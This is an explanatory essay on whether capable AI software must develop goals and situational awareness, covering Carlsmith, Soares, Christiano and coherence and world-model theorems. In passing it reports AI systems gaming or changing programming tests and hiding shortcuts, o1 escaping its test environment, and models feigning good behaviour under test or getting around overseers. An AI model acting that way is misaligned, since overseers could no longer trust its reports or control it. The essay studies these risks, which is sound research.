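# Can capable software be built without situational awareness or goal-directed behaviour emerging?

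## What would it mean for software to be capable but have no goals and no knowledge of its situation?

An AI system can have goal-directed behaviour and situational awareness in addition to skill at its task. Its behaviour is goal-directed if it keeps bringing about a certain outcome from different starting points and despite obstacles. It has situational awareness if it has usable knowledge of what it is and of its present circumstances, for example that it is a language model and that somebody is testing it. Most software has neither property. A pocket calculator does long division faster than any person, but it has no goals and no information about what it is.

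AI researchers disagree about whether software can still lack goals and knowledge of its situation as it takes on harder work. Some expect highly capable systems with no goals of their own. Others expect goals and self-knowledge to develop along with the ability to do hard things, even if nobody asks for them. Much of the interest in this question comes from concerns about safety. A system that can tell a test from real use could behave well only in the test, and a system that plans towards an outcome may have a reason to resist people who want a different one.

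### How developers make a modern model

In conventional software, a programmer writes each rule, so the software has a goal only if somebody put it there. In deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, developers set up a network of simple processing units, feed it examples, and let an algorithm adjust the strength of the connections (the weights) when the output is wrong. Nobody writes the resulting rules or can simply read them off the weights. Goals or self-knowledge could therefore form in a network without any designer choosing them.

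The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages of training a language model. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model learns to predict how each passage in an enormous body of text continues. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given, whether by writing more of a recipe or the next angry reply in a quarrel on a web forum.

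Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. Developers train the model further on smaller sets of chosen examples. They also use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to a high score, known as the reward. The score may reflect human raters' preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Developers also train many models to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

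Developers often put a scaffold around the finished model, which is ordinary program code that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools and memory, and acts on its outputs. A goal could get into the product through the training text, which is full of people pursuing goals, through the reward, which is higher for some outcomes than others, or through the scaffold, which may contain an instruction to keep going until the job is done.

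### Two senses of having a goal

In the behavioural sense, a system has a goal if it reliably reaches a certain outcome, whatever goes on inside it. A short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting a guess has a goal in this sense, because it still arrives at 1.414 if someone overwrites the guess halfway through. A standard example in the literature is a mouse in a maze with a piece of cheese. The mouse counts as directed at the cheese to the extent that an observer can predict its turns by assuming it makes the best choices for getting there. A mouse that wanders at random counts as least directed. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) discuss this example at length in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, though they deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively.

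Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use the stricter, internal sense of having a goal only for a system that consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent with three learned parts. One estimates the current state of its surroundings, another predicts how that state will change after a given action, and the third predicts the reward in each state. PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, adds up the expected reward and refines its plan. An engineer can point to the component that contains PlaNet's goal. Nobody builds such a component into a single large network, but training may produce something that serves the same function, spread across the weights.

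Behaviour alone often cannot show which sense applies. A system that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the skill, and one that behaves as its makers hoped may be pursuing some other outcome. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, therefore looked for both senses in one system. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through text mazes one step at a time and compared its moves with the best possible route. It made more mistakes in mazes that were larger or had more walls, but rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its moves off the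 best route went towards the key.

It is unclear from the moves whether the key was a second goal or a habit picked up from the many texts in which keys matter. So the team also trained probes, small classifiers used to look for information in a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a coarse map, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal square, and plans several moves long. That is decent evidence that the model represented a goal internally. But this was a toy setting where the prompt had supplied the goal, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether models acquire goals that nobody gave them.

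Ngo's earlier breakdown of agency has six parts. A fully goal-directed system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects it (self-awareness). It considers many possible sequences of action, including long ones (planning), and chooses among them by the value of their results (consequentialism). Its choices respond to effects that are distant in space or time (scale), its parts all work towards one plan (coherence), and it revises the plan when circumstances change (flexibility). Each of these comes in degrees, and a system can have much of one and little of another. A satellite navigator that steers drivers around a traffic jam has a little consequentialism but not much of the other five. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* likewise treats goal-directedness as a continuum, from simple dynamical systems through organisms to present-day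 AI.

### Agentic planning and strategic awareness

Arguments about dangerous AI usually rest on a narrower property than having goals, which Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls agentic planning. A system plans in this sense if it uses a model of the world to predict the results of its possible actions, then chooses and carries out actions whose results rate highly by some criterion. Carlsmith doesn't require a particular algorithm, only that this description fit the system closely enough to be useful for predicting its behaviour.

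The game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero qualify as goal-directed, and so does MuZero, which learns a model of a game and then plans with it. Thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill do not. A forest fire spreads around many obstacles, so it passes a loose behavioural test for having a goal, but nothing in it predicts anything. A system that only writes plans does not qualify either. A language model that continues the words "an excellent business plan" may produce a very good one, but that does not mean it chose its output to make the business succeed. Carlsmith left some cases open, including AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft with long, flexible manoeuvres but may or may not represent their distant consequences.

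A system can meet the definition even if its objectives are short-term or changing and it plans only in some circumstances. A program that only answers questions can count, and so can a group of programs even if none of them plans by itself.

Strategic awareness further requires that the planner's world model be good enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power over people and resources. As a rough test, a system with such a model could answer questions about what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as a person can. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. Carlsmith judges that self-driving cars lack it too, although they plan routes through real streets.

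### Situational awareness

Strategic awareness concerns the world at large, while situational awareness concerns the system's own place in it. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland et al., 2023) defines a model as situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers build, test and deploy models of its kind, can recognise which of those stages it is currently in, and knows that all this applies to itself.

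Berglund and colleagues illustrate the last condition, which is easy to overlook, with an example in which Brad Pitt wakes up with total amnesia and reads a newspaper story about the actor Brad Pitt. He now knows facts about Brad Pitt, but if the story mentions a medicine that Brad Pitt must take every day, he will not look for it until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. A language model can be in the same position. Its training text includes papers on how safety tests work, and it may be able to summarise them without connecting them to the conversation it is having. Berglund and colleagues thought that base models at the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, were at best in roughly this state, in that they might have some of the general knowledge but could not apply it to themselves.

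A system can have knowledge of its situation without using it, so Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, divide situational awareness into self-knowledge, inference and action. None of these requires consciousness. Ngo and colleagues stress that situational awareness shows in behaviour, where researchers can test for it, and that it ranges from basic to advanced. A system with an advanced form could use knowledge of which behaviour its supervisors are looking for, or of how copies of it might be running elsewhere. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) sets the threshold at what a model would need to understand to feign good behaviour during training, including what the training rewards.

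*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) proposes five levels of situational awareness, from lowest to highest: recognising oneself as an AI, telling one context from another (such as testing from deployment), understanding one's own training, reasoning about how one's outputs affect one's own future, and predicting one's own behaviour. Systems might not develop these abilities in that order. A system might predict its own mistakes quite well, a top-level ability, without knowing whether anyone is testing it.

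### Four systems that differ in both properties

A table with two rows and two columns shows that software can have goals without knowledge of its situation, or the reverse, but the table is crude because both properties come in degrees.

| | Little or no knowledge of its situation | Much knowledge that bears on its situation |
|---|---|---|
| **No stable goal** | Protein-structure predictor (AlphaFold 3) | Base language model |
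| **Plans towards a goal** | Chess engine (AlphaZero) | Coding agent (Claude Code) |

AlphaFold 3 predicts the shape of molecules from their composition. It does not choose actions to reach an outcome, and its data contains nothing about AI. AlphaZero is a planner, because it searches for moves that lead to a win, but it has no information about anything outside the game.

The base language model is the least familiar of the four. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares it to an author. In one of the paper's examples, a base model continues a story about David, whose former colleague wants him to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself. The model has David write a lukewarm reference. To do this, it has to represent David's ambition, but the ambition belongs to the character. Given a different opening, the same model would write a character with the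 opposite aims. Its place in the right-hand column also needs qualifying, because it may have a great deal of information about AI and still be in the amnesiac's position.

On this account, post-training refines one of the many characters, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues leave open whether a model also has some agency outside that character. A coding agent puts the Assistant in a scaffold, where it works on a piece of software over many steps, checking results and changing course when something fails. It can usually also report that it is an AI model. Its goal-directedness and knowledge of its situation are both still partial. The user supplies the goal, and the agent need not have any objective once the task is over.

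### Three claims that need separate evidence

People debating software like AlphaFold tend to conflate three claims. The possibility claim is that software could do very demanding work, up to running a research programme, without goals or knowledge of its situation. The default claim is that ordinary training, without special precautions, produces such software. The competitiveness claim is that such software can compete with software that has goals. Someone could accept that a goalless research system is possible and still expect every real attempt at one to develop goals, or expect the laboratories that insist on building one to fall behind.

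Carlsmith's reasons for expecting agentic planning and strategic awareness divide fairly well along these lines. He gives most weight to usefulness. Selling a product or running an experiment involves choosing actions by their predicted results, so a system that cannot do this will be worth less, which counts against competitiveness. His other reasons count against the default claim. Even where a task does not need a planner, training a general planner and then adapting it may be the cheapest way to automate the task. Carlsmith compares this to a world where the only cheap tables are made of flammable wood, so people end up with flammable tables although nobody wanted them to burn. A system trained only to predict text might also learn to plan internally as a byproduct, without its designers noticing.

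He also gives reasons for doubt. Translating languages and classifying proteins do not seem to need either property, at least at 2021 levels of performance, and specialised systems may need less of both. He adds that people have often been wrong when they argued that machines would need an ability for a task because humans use it.

Specialised systems already in use show that software can be capable at its own tasks without having goals or knowledge of its situation. Whether this is also possible for a system that succeeds at a wide range of tasks is partly a mathematical question about what any such system must contain. Attempts to build systems without these properties, by withholding information from a model or dividing an agent's work among separate services, help test both whether such systems are possible and whether they can compete with systems that have the properties, since the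 attempts can reveal how much performance is lost.

The default claim depends on measurements of trained models, which may give different answers for the two properties. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies on eight properties relevant to losing control of AI. They rated agency "weakly plausible" and situational awareness "weakly implausible". These labels describe the strength and direction of the evidence, not probabilities. The rating for situational awareness depended on how strictly the studies were scored. Stricter scoring would have made it "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could have made it "weakly plausible". In the studies that did find situational awareness, self-knowledge was hard to distinguish from memorised text. The review also covers models only up to mid-2025, so it is a weak guide to situational awareness in the models of late 2026.

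## Does achieving difficult things require wanting them?

Measurements of particular models, such as those Uuk and colleagues graded, go out of date quickly. Many researchers who expect goals to emerge rely more on an argument about the tasks. Difficult tasks take a long time and involve setbacks, so perhaps only a system that keeps pursuing an outcome will finish them. If that is right, software without goals could never do the hardest work, and better measurements could only show when goals emerge.

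### Usefulness, cheap methods and byproducts

Carlsmith puts more weight on the usefulness of planning and strategic awareness than on his other two reasons for expecting them, which are that efficient development methods may produce them and that they may arise as byproducts. He thinks planning helps most in complicated, unfamiliar environments that leave little room for trial and error. A firm cannot launch the same product ten thousand times and keep the version that sold best, so it has to predict what customers will do. Planning might also help a system that never acts directly in the world. A forecasting program, for example, could forecast better if it planned which data to look at and which lines of reasoning to follow.

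Perhaps most useful tasks have few examples to train on. If so, it may be cheaper to build one system that learns new tasks quickly than to automate each task separately. Developers might get such a system by training planners in simulated worlds full of other agents and then adapting them to particular jobs.

Carlsmith thinks planning is more likely to emerge as an unintended byproduct the more useful it is, because heavy optimisation tends to find whatever works. The byproduct argument therefore depends partly on the usefulness argument. If planners had no special advantage at the work people want done, both arguments would weaken, and Carlsmith says he would find that a substantial comfort.

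He is nevertheless wary of the usefulness argument. When he wrote, programs could already write complex code, but it was unclear whether they planned at all, even though it would have been natural to suppose that writing such code required high-level planning. By the same style of reasoning, someone might conclude that squirrels plan for the winter because they bury nuts.

### A world that interferes with plans

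In 2023, language models were poor at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and showed little sign of wanting anything. That year Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the stronger claim that these two observations were more or less the same fact. He was responding to people who took the models' apparent lack of wants as good news that ought to change the minds of those who had predicted agents.

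He meant wanting "in the behaviourist sense", which is goal-directed behaviour, with or without feelings. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might say it of a blender that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

The argument is that long real-world tasks keep going wrong in unforeseen ways, so a system that drifted to a new target after each setback would rarely reach its original one. A system that succeeds reliably must therefore keep returning to one target, and to that extent it behaves as though it wants something. Soares found this almost tautological, writing that it would be a contradiction, or at least an extreme surprise, if AI began to succeed at long tasks without becoming more want-like. He offered this as an intuition and did not base it on the coherence theorems, which derive goals from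 the consistency of an agent's choices.

Soares added that an AI's goal need not be the one its developers trained for. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans ended up wanting good meals and friends who admire them, and they invented birth control, which lets them avoid having descendants. He argued that an AI that can do long tasks must pursue something, but that its goal could easily be a mix of things that correlated with success in training.

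Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares expanded the argument in chapter 3 of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Road to Wanting*, a supplement to the book, gives a thermostat that keeps a house between 70 and 74°F as one of the simplest examples of want-like behaviour. It steers the temperature but doesn't predict or learn, so if its thermometer jams at 67°F, it will run the heater indefinitely.

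In 1915, the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported on a digger wasp that drags a cricket to her burrow, goes in to inspect, and comes out to fetch the cricket. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, and she did this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp learned after two or three rounds to take the cricket straight in. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that each small step from fixed routine towards learning and prediction brings a benefit. They argue that if planning had helped only at the human level, mice would still have brains the size of a spider's. They also compare a driver who has memorised a series of turns with one who has learned the street map and can work out new routes.

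*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, another of the book's supplements, applies this argument to medicine tentatively. It allows that curing Alzheimer's disease might need only good intuitions about drugs, but suggests that curing cancer is more likely to need something beyond today's scientists, and curing ageing a dogged, strategic system. It also cites a security exercise in which OpenAI's model o1 got out of its test environment to repair a broken test, although its developers had trained it on general puzzles, not to hack. This is a good example of persistence, but the exercise had given o1 its target, so the case fits a system that pursues whatever people assign to it as well as one with aims of its own.

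A system can be strongly goal-directed within a task without being goal-directed in the rest of the world, at least where the task is as self-contained as chess. Soares counted a chess engine as wanting checkmate because it gets there however its opponent moves. A critic replied that the engine does nothing if someone tips over the board. The engine plans many moves ahead, but it persists only against obstacles that its model of the game can represent.

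### A plan with a trillion branches

Soares's best supporting point is that a plan covering every possible outcome can be too long to write in advance. Suppose a biologist intends to run twelve experiments, each with ten possible results, and the right next step depends on everything found so far. A complete plan must cover 10 situations after the first result, 100 after the second, and a trillion after the twelfth. At one second per situation, the last set alone would take about 32,000 years to write. If the biologist instead consults a reasoner after each result, the reasoner has to answer just twelve times, because each experiment has only one actual result.

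Writing the full plan would be even harder than the arithmetic suggests. A surprising result may force the biologist to rethink the theory behind the experiments, and whoever wrote the plan would have to do that rethinking in advance for every theory that might turn out to be true. Soares therefore describes a reasoner as a way of compressing a plan.

Soares uses this to argue against the idea of a safe "oracle", a system that would hand over a complete plan for something like a cure and then stop. The oracle might find no plan or run out of time and memory. It might return a plan that involves running a reasoner as events unfold, and people would then have to make that reasoner safe. Or it might need each new observation and reply with one next step, possibly a step nobody understands. Soares thinks calling such a system an oracle only makes people feel safer than they should.

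The arithmetic proves that something must respond to events, but not that it needs an aim of its own. Even a large number of branches can be easy to deal with. A thermostat, for example, handles every possible sequence of temperatures with two rules. The difficulty comes when the right responses follow no short rule known beforehand, as in research. Even then, the biologist's reasoner could be a program that answers "Which experiment would teach us most about this disease?" twelve times without being directed at the cure. The biologist would supply the aim by asking the same question each time.

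### Answering the question without having the aim

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked on training language models from human feedback, objected to Soares that a system can be good at working out which action leads to X without wanting X or anything else. One way to test this is to ask the system how to achieve Y instead. If it still steers towards X, it has an aim of its own, but if it gives equally good advice about Y, it has a general skill at predicting which actions lead to which outcomes.

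Christiano agreed that agents built on language models already reorient towards a target when something blocks them. But a user can change the target by changing the prompt, while arguments about dangerous AI depend on aims that people cannot control or test for. He thought Soares was moving between two meanings of "wanting". If it just means steering towards an assigned task, then a system doing long tasks wants things almost by definition, but it doesn't follow that the system will undermine its overseers.

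He did expect more powerful systems to want things more often, but for a different reason. He thought a system that gets high reward across many different situations is particularly likely to want reward, or something that correlated with reward throughout training. On that view, task length isn't especially important, and each new language model is evidence one way or the other.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, gave an example of how an AI could do a long task without wanting the long-term outcome. Suppose developers want an AI to achieve something over six months. They could wait and score the outcome, which gives them one score per attempt. Or a person could review each hour of the AI's actions and rate how well they seemed to serve the objective, which at forty hours a week gives about a thousand ratings. Training on those ratings favours actions that look good to the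 reviewer. If this training makes the AI want something, it is more likely to want the reviewer's approval of the past hour than the result in six months.

Greenblatt compared the arrangement to a manager who keeps redirecting a short-sighted employee's work towards a distant goal. He conceded that it might perform worse, because what looks good to a reviewer will often differ from what works best. Whether such systems could compete depends a good deal on how much worse they would perform, which is unclear.

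The manager could also be a set of programs. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's planning with one program that proposes plans, another that predicts earnings, a third that predicts whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth that breaks the plan into smaller tasks. No single program has the goal of raising earnings lawfully, but together they plan towards it. People could do some of these jobs as a check, but this would be slower. Carlsmith expects the demand for efficiency to remove people from these roles over time. Eric Drexler, who advocates building AI as separate services, disputes this.

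Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, replied to Christiano and Greenblatt that a system that wants what its prompt tells it to want still wants something. He thought that wanting was a matter of degree and that language models in scaffolds already did some of it. Soares had claimed only that the ability to do long tasks goes with wanting, and whether people could see and control the wants was a separate question. Kokotajlo agreed that the outlook would be fairly good if powerful models kept writing out their reasoning faithfully. He was working on what might happen if they stopped, for example if a model began to use euphemisms when reasoning about its own misbehaviour.

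Much of this disagreement is about whether "the AI" means the trained model or the whole system that includes it. Soares and Kokotajlo are right about the whole system, since anything that reliably finishes a long task despite surprises must keep adjusting its actions toward a target. Christiano and Greenblatt are also right that the target may be in a prompt, a scaffold or a manager's instructions, where people can read and replace it, so the argument from difficult tasks does not show that the model itself must contain a standing goal.

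A replaceable goal isn't necessarily a safe one. *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, also from the book's supplements, describes an AI that saves merchants money by finding a way to cut a middleman out of a delivery network. The same skill would help it notice that its human overseers were slowing the work down and find a way around them. This could happen even if the goal came from the prompt, because changing the prompt later doesn't undo what the system has already done. But a system could also have a competing goal, such as acting honestly, that takes priority when the two conflict, as often happens in people.

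### When rules of thumb beat reasoning

In his later report on scheming, Carlsmith gives a reason to take learned routines more seriously than rigid ones like the first wasp's, which the argument has so far treated as the alternative to planning. A bond trader with the right rules of thumb will often do better than one who reasons explicitly about every trade, because any real mind has limited time and computing power. The same rules would fail if the trader moved to cryptocurrency. Explicit reasoning about goals is therefore more useful when a system must adapt to many different environments, and habits are more useful when it must act quickly in a narrow range of them.

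Carlsmith calls goal-directedness "clean" if a system's goal can be separated from the machinery that pursues it, so that the same machinery would pursue a different goal if given one. In "messy" goal-directedness, behaviour comes from a mix of habits, impulses and local desires, and goals are hard to tell apart from beliefs or skills. People seem to be somewhere in between. They can work out how to do an unfamiliar task when it is described to them, but they also find themselves reaching for a cookie without having decided to. Carlsmith expects AI at around the human level, and even somewhat above it, to remain messy to some extent.

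Messiness makes it harder to argue from difficult tasks to goals, since a system could do much difficult work with habits that wouldn't amount to a coherent goal in other settings. But it also makes Christiano's test harder to pass. Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work. Bob will probably do the job worse because his compassion interferes. If a model's skills and values are similarly mixed, a new prompt may only partly redirect it. Messy systems can also still be harmful, as human history shows.

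Some critics think it is a mistake to describe computers as wanting anything. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, argues that a computer only follows simple instructions, and that goal-oriented behaviour in AI is a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency. The point about simple instructions would also apply to people. As Carlsmith notes, all complex thought consists of many simpler steps, and that doesn't settle whether the whole resembles a person planning a trip. A goal that came from training would also still steer the system. The post makes a stronger point when it warns that people who cannot follow a complicated algorithm may mistake its complexity for desire.

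### The 2023 forecasts in late 2026

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, treats this kind of progress as growth in initiative. It cites 2025 measurements by the research organisation METR, which showed exponential growth in the length of tasks AI could complete.

Soares's forecast has held up on his own definition of wanting. An agent can't get through a day's programming unless it notices when its code fails, tries something else and returns to the job. But the forecast holds mostly because his definition counts any agent that reliably finishes such tasks as wanting to finish them. Christiano had complained about this in 2023, when he asked for an example of a task that AI could not do before it became want-like. A participant sympathetic to Soares offered a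 test that Soares had proposed in another discussion, which was to train a model only on text from before 1990, ask it what superintelligent machines should do, and see whether it comes up with the idea of specifying human values indirectly, without trying to list them. This would be a good test of original thought, but it's hard to see how the result would show whether the model wanted anything.

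The sceptics' forecasts were not much easier to score. One sceptic gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI could write novels that readers liked at least as often as a random novel from an American bookshop. If that happened, the forecaster gave an 85% chance that it would be possible with systems about as tool-like as GPT-4, and expected most real-world agency to come from scaffolds. Other participants objected that nobody had said how to measure "tool-like", which was the main point in dispute. The forecaster offered to work out a test together and suggested asking AI researchers to rate how want-like a system seemed. Such a poll would have produced a number, but the researchers would have disagreed about the same thing.

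Greenblatt's reassurance depended on conditions that have since changed. In 2023 people wrote the prompts and scaffolds by hand and could read the model's intermediate reasoning, so they knew where an agent's goals came from. He warned that this would no longer hold if most of an agent's ability came from extensive reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is now a standard part of training agents.

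Some of the results look more like what Christiano expected than what Soares did. *Aren't AIs just tools?* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic, sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers directly or by changing the tests. Some users said that it hid these shortcuts in other files. The cheating had no obvious connection with the length of the task, and it kept leading to passed tests, which training plausibly rewarded. These reports alone don't show whether the model had a goal or just a habit that training had rewarded, but its users had asked for working code, so the target of passing the tests did not come from the prompt.

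## What do the mathematical results prove about goals and world models?

Soares based his claim about long tasks on intuition. Other researchers have tried to prove that capable agents must have goals, or at least a model of the world. Their theorems make assumptions about the agent, and much of the dispute is about whether those assumptions would have to hold for capable software.

### The money pump

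Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, juice to tea, and coffee to juice, and will pay one unit of money each time it swaps a drink for one it prefers. It starts with a coffee and 100 units. A trader sells it a tea, then a juice, then a coffee. The agent has a coffee again, but only 97 units. After 33 rounds it has one unit left and the same drink it started with. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump.

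The agent would escape the pump if it ranked the three drinks in a single order. Coherence theorems extend this idea to gambles. The best known, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, places four conditions on an agent's preferences:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options, even if it finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: its preferences do not run in circles.
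- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third possibility into two options does not change which one it prefers.

An agent that meets all four behaves as though it gave each outcome a number, called a utility, and chose the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. If its utilities are 0 for coffee, 6 for tea and 10 for juice, it will choose tea over a coin toss between coffee and juice, which averages 5.

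Some people took this as a reason to expect advanced AI to have goals. They argued that a highly capable system would not accept a series of trades that was sure to lose it money, so it must maximise expected utility, and a system that maximises something has a goal.

### Why random twitching counts as coherent

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that this last step fails because a utility function can cover whole histories of the world. For example, a robot that twitches at random perfectly maximises a function that, for each possible history so far, assigns 1 to the twitch the robot in fact makes next and 0 to anything else it could do. A similar function can be built for any other system, whatever it does. Even the buyer of drinks might have wanted exactly that series of purchases. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example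 of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't money-pumped this traveller, who wanted to spend time in Paris.

We therefore can't tell whether a system steers towards an outcome from different starting points just from knowing that it maximises expected utility. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah concluded that even a superintelligent system need not have goals, because programmers can write algorithms that choose actions without rating their consequences. He still thought economic efficiency would probably lead to goal-directed systems by default. One reader suggested a program that only proves or disproves statements as an example of AI without goals. Shah agreed, but added that the program's behaviour would become goal-directed if someone used it to choose actions by asking which one would maximise some quantity.

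In his 2023 essay *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley questioned a different step. An agent may have no preference between a job in Oslo and a job in Lima without finding them equally good. If it found them equally good, a slightly higher salary in Oslo would make it prefer Oslo, but this agent still has no preference. Its preferences are incomplete, which violates the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

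An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid a sure loss without first ranking everything on one scale. It could fall into another money pump by swapping the better-paid Oslo job for Lima, then swapping Lima for the Oslo job without the extra unit, which would leave it one unit poorer. But nothing forces it to make the second swap. Thornley's agent never chooses an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down, so it stays with Lima. The drawback is that the agent must remember its past options, and from then on it acts as though it preferred Lima to the lower-paid Oslo job.

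### Coherence as a pressure towards goals

In a reply for the research organisation AI Impacts, Katja Grace accepted that coherence rules out no behaviour but thought it could still make some behaviour more likely. An observer can invent a utility function to fit anything an agent does, but the agent's real preferences may conflict. She compared two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are enjoying sitting there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The second car will probably drive off once the couple agree.

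In another of her examples, an assistant program agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes at $7, and then switches to an evenings-only membership to save $1. It ends up paying $6 for less than it could have had for $5. The program might have wanted exactly that sequence of deals. But if it wanted a good membership and more money, and weighed the two inconsistently, both the program and its makers have a reason to change it, and more consistent competitors may do better.

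Grace expects such changes to leave most of an agent's preferences as they were. An agent that is inconsistent about whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen will more likely settle on twelve than develop a desire to twitch in a particular order. It will then waste less effort and pursue its existing aims more forcefully. She doesn't claim that this makes advanced AI goal-directed. Humans are still inconsistent about some gambles after hundreds of thousands of years, so the pressure towards consistency can't be overwhelming, and it may not affect a system that has nothing like preferences.

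Richard Ngo replied that nobody knows what it means for a real agent to have preferences apart from its behaviour. He compared utility to a video game character's health points. Someone could prove theorems about health points, but they would not help a surgeon design an artificial liver. Shah and Grace came close to agreeing that coherence might turn weak goals into strong ones but can't prove that an intelligent system has goals in the first place. This gives no reason to expect a protein-structure predictor to acquire goals, though it could matter for a coding agent whose training has left it with conflicting tendencies.

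A defender of the original argument replied to Shah that training should remove odd preferences for particular histories, because reinforcement learning that scores later outcomes will penalise a strategy that runs in circles. That is plausible, but then scoring outcomes produces the goal, and the coherence theorem adds little.

### Robust decisions require causal knowledge

Another group of theorems is about what a capable agent must know. The oldest is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. The theorem is weaker than its common summary, "every good controller of a system must be a model of that system", because a controller that always takes the same action can satisfy it.

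Richens and Everitt (2024) proved something closer to the popular summary in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They consider an agent that makes a decision from partial information, such as a doctor judging which patients are at high risk. The situation then changes in a way the agent knows about, such as the doctor moving to a ward where the patients have already had a certain treatment. The agent's regret, written δ, is how far its expected score falls below the best possible score.

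The theorem assumes that the agent has low regret after a very large set of changes, including changes to every variable in the environment and random mixtures of changes. It also assumes that the best decision depends on the state of the environment and that the decision does not affect the environment. Under these conditions, the agent's decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal relations among all the variables that influence the score.

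The reconstruction finds mixtures of changes at which the best decision flips. Suppose a doctor should treat a patient after change A but not after change B. If treating and not treating are equally good when A has a probability of one quarter and B three quarters, then treating must gain three times as much after A as it loses after B. Enough of these comparisons reveal the whole causal model for almost all decision problems of this kind. The reconstruction is exact when regret is zero, but when regret is small, the errors grow in proportion to it and the weakest causal links may be impossible to recover.

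The theorem also covers classifiers and forecasting programs, which may be scored only on accuracy. A forecaster that stays accurate after every such change must have learned what causes what, but it need not choose its forecasts for their effects on the world. A rich world model can therefore exist without goal-directed behaviour. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) later extended the result to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

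### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that pursue goals over many steps. The agent's environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which state it is in and has at least two actions. The probability that a given action moves it from one state to another never changes, and it can get from any state to any other. Its goal comes from outside and may be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between sequences. The depth of the goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. A robot that must clean the kitchen, then clean the living room, and then return to its charger has a goal of depth three.

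The agent must be competent at every goal up to depth n. Its failure rate, δ, is measured relative to the best possible agent, so its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best agent would reach a goal 80% of the time, this agent must reach it at least 72% of the time.

To recover the world model, a researcher gives the agent a series of either-or goals and watches its first action. Suppose a robot's attempts to open a sticky door succeed 70% of the time. The researcher tells it to try ten times, and it succeeds at the goal if the door opens at most r times or if it opens more than r times, depending on which outcome its first action commits it to. When r is 6, "more than 6" is the better choice, with a 65% chance. When r is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 62% chance. A perfect agent therefore switches from "more than" to "at most"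 when r reaches 7, and the researcher can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less exact.

Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives a model of the whole environment. If p is the true probability of one such transition, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

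When p is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, an agent competent at goals of depth 51 gives an error of at most about 0.105. At depth 5,001, the maximum falls to about 0.011. It also shrinks with depth for agents that often fail. With δ at 0.9, an agent only a tenth as successful as the best possible one gives an error of at most about 0.032 at depth 5,001. Any agent that is competent at deep enough goals must therefore have learned an accurate world model, although it need not have learned some rare transitions.

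By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities if it looks only one step ahead. A robot that has one chance to open a door needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not whether it works 30% or 90% of the time. The proof shows that good one-step choices don't require a world model, not that agents that make them lack one.

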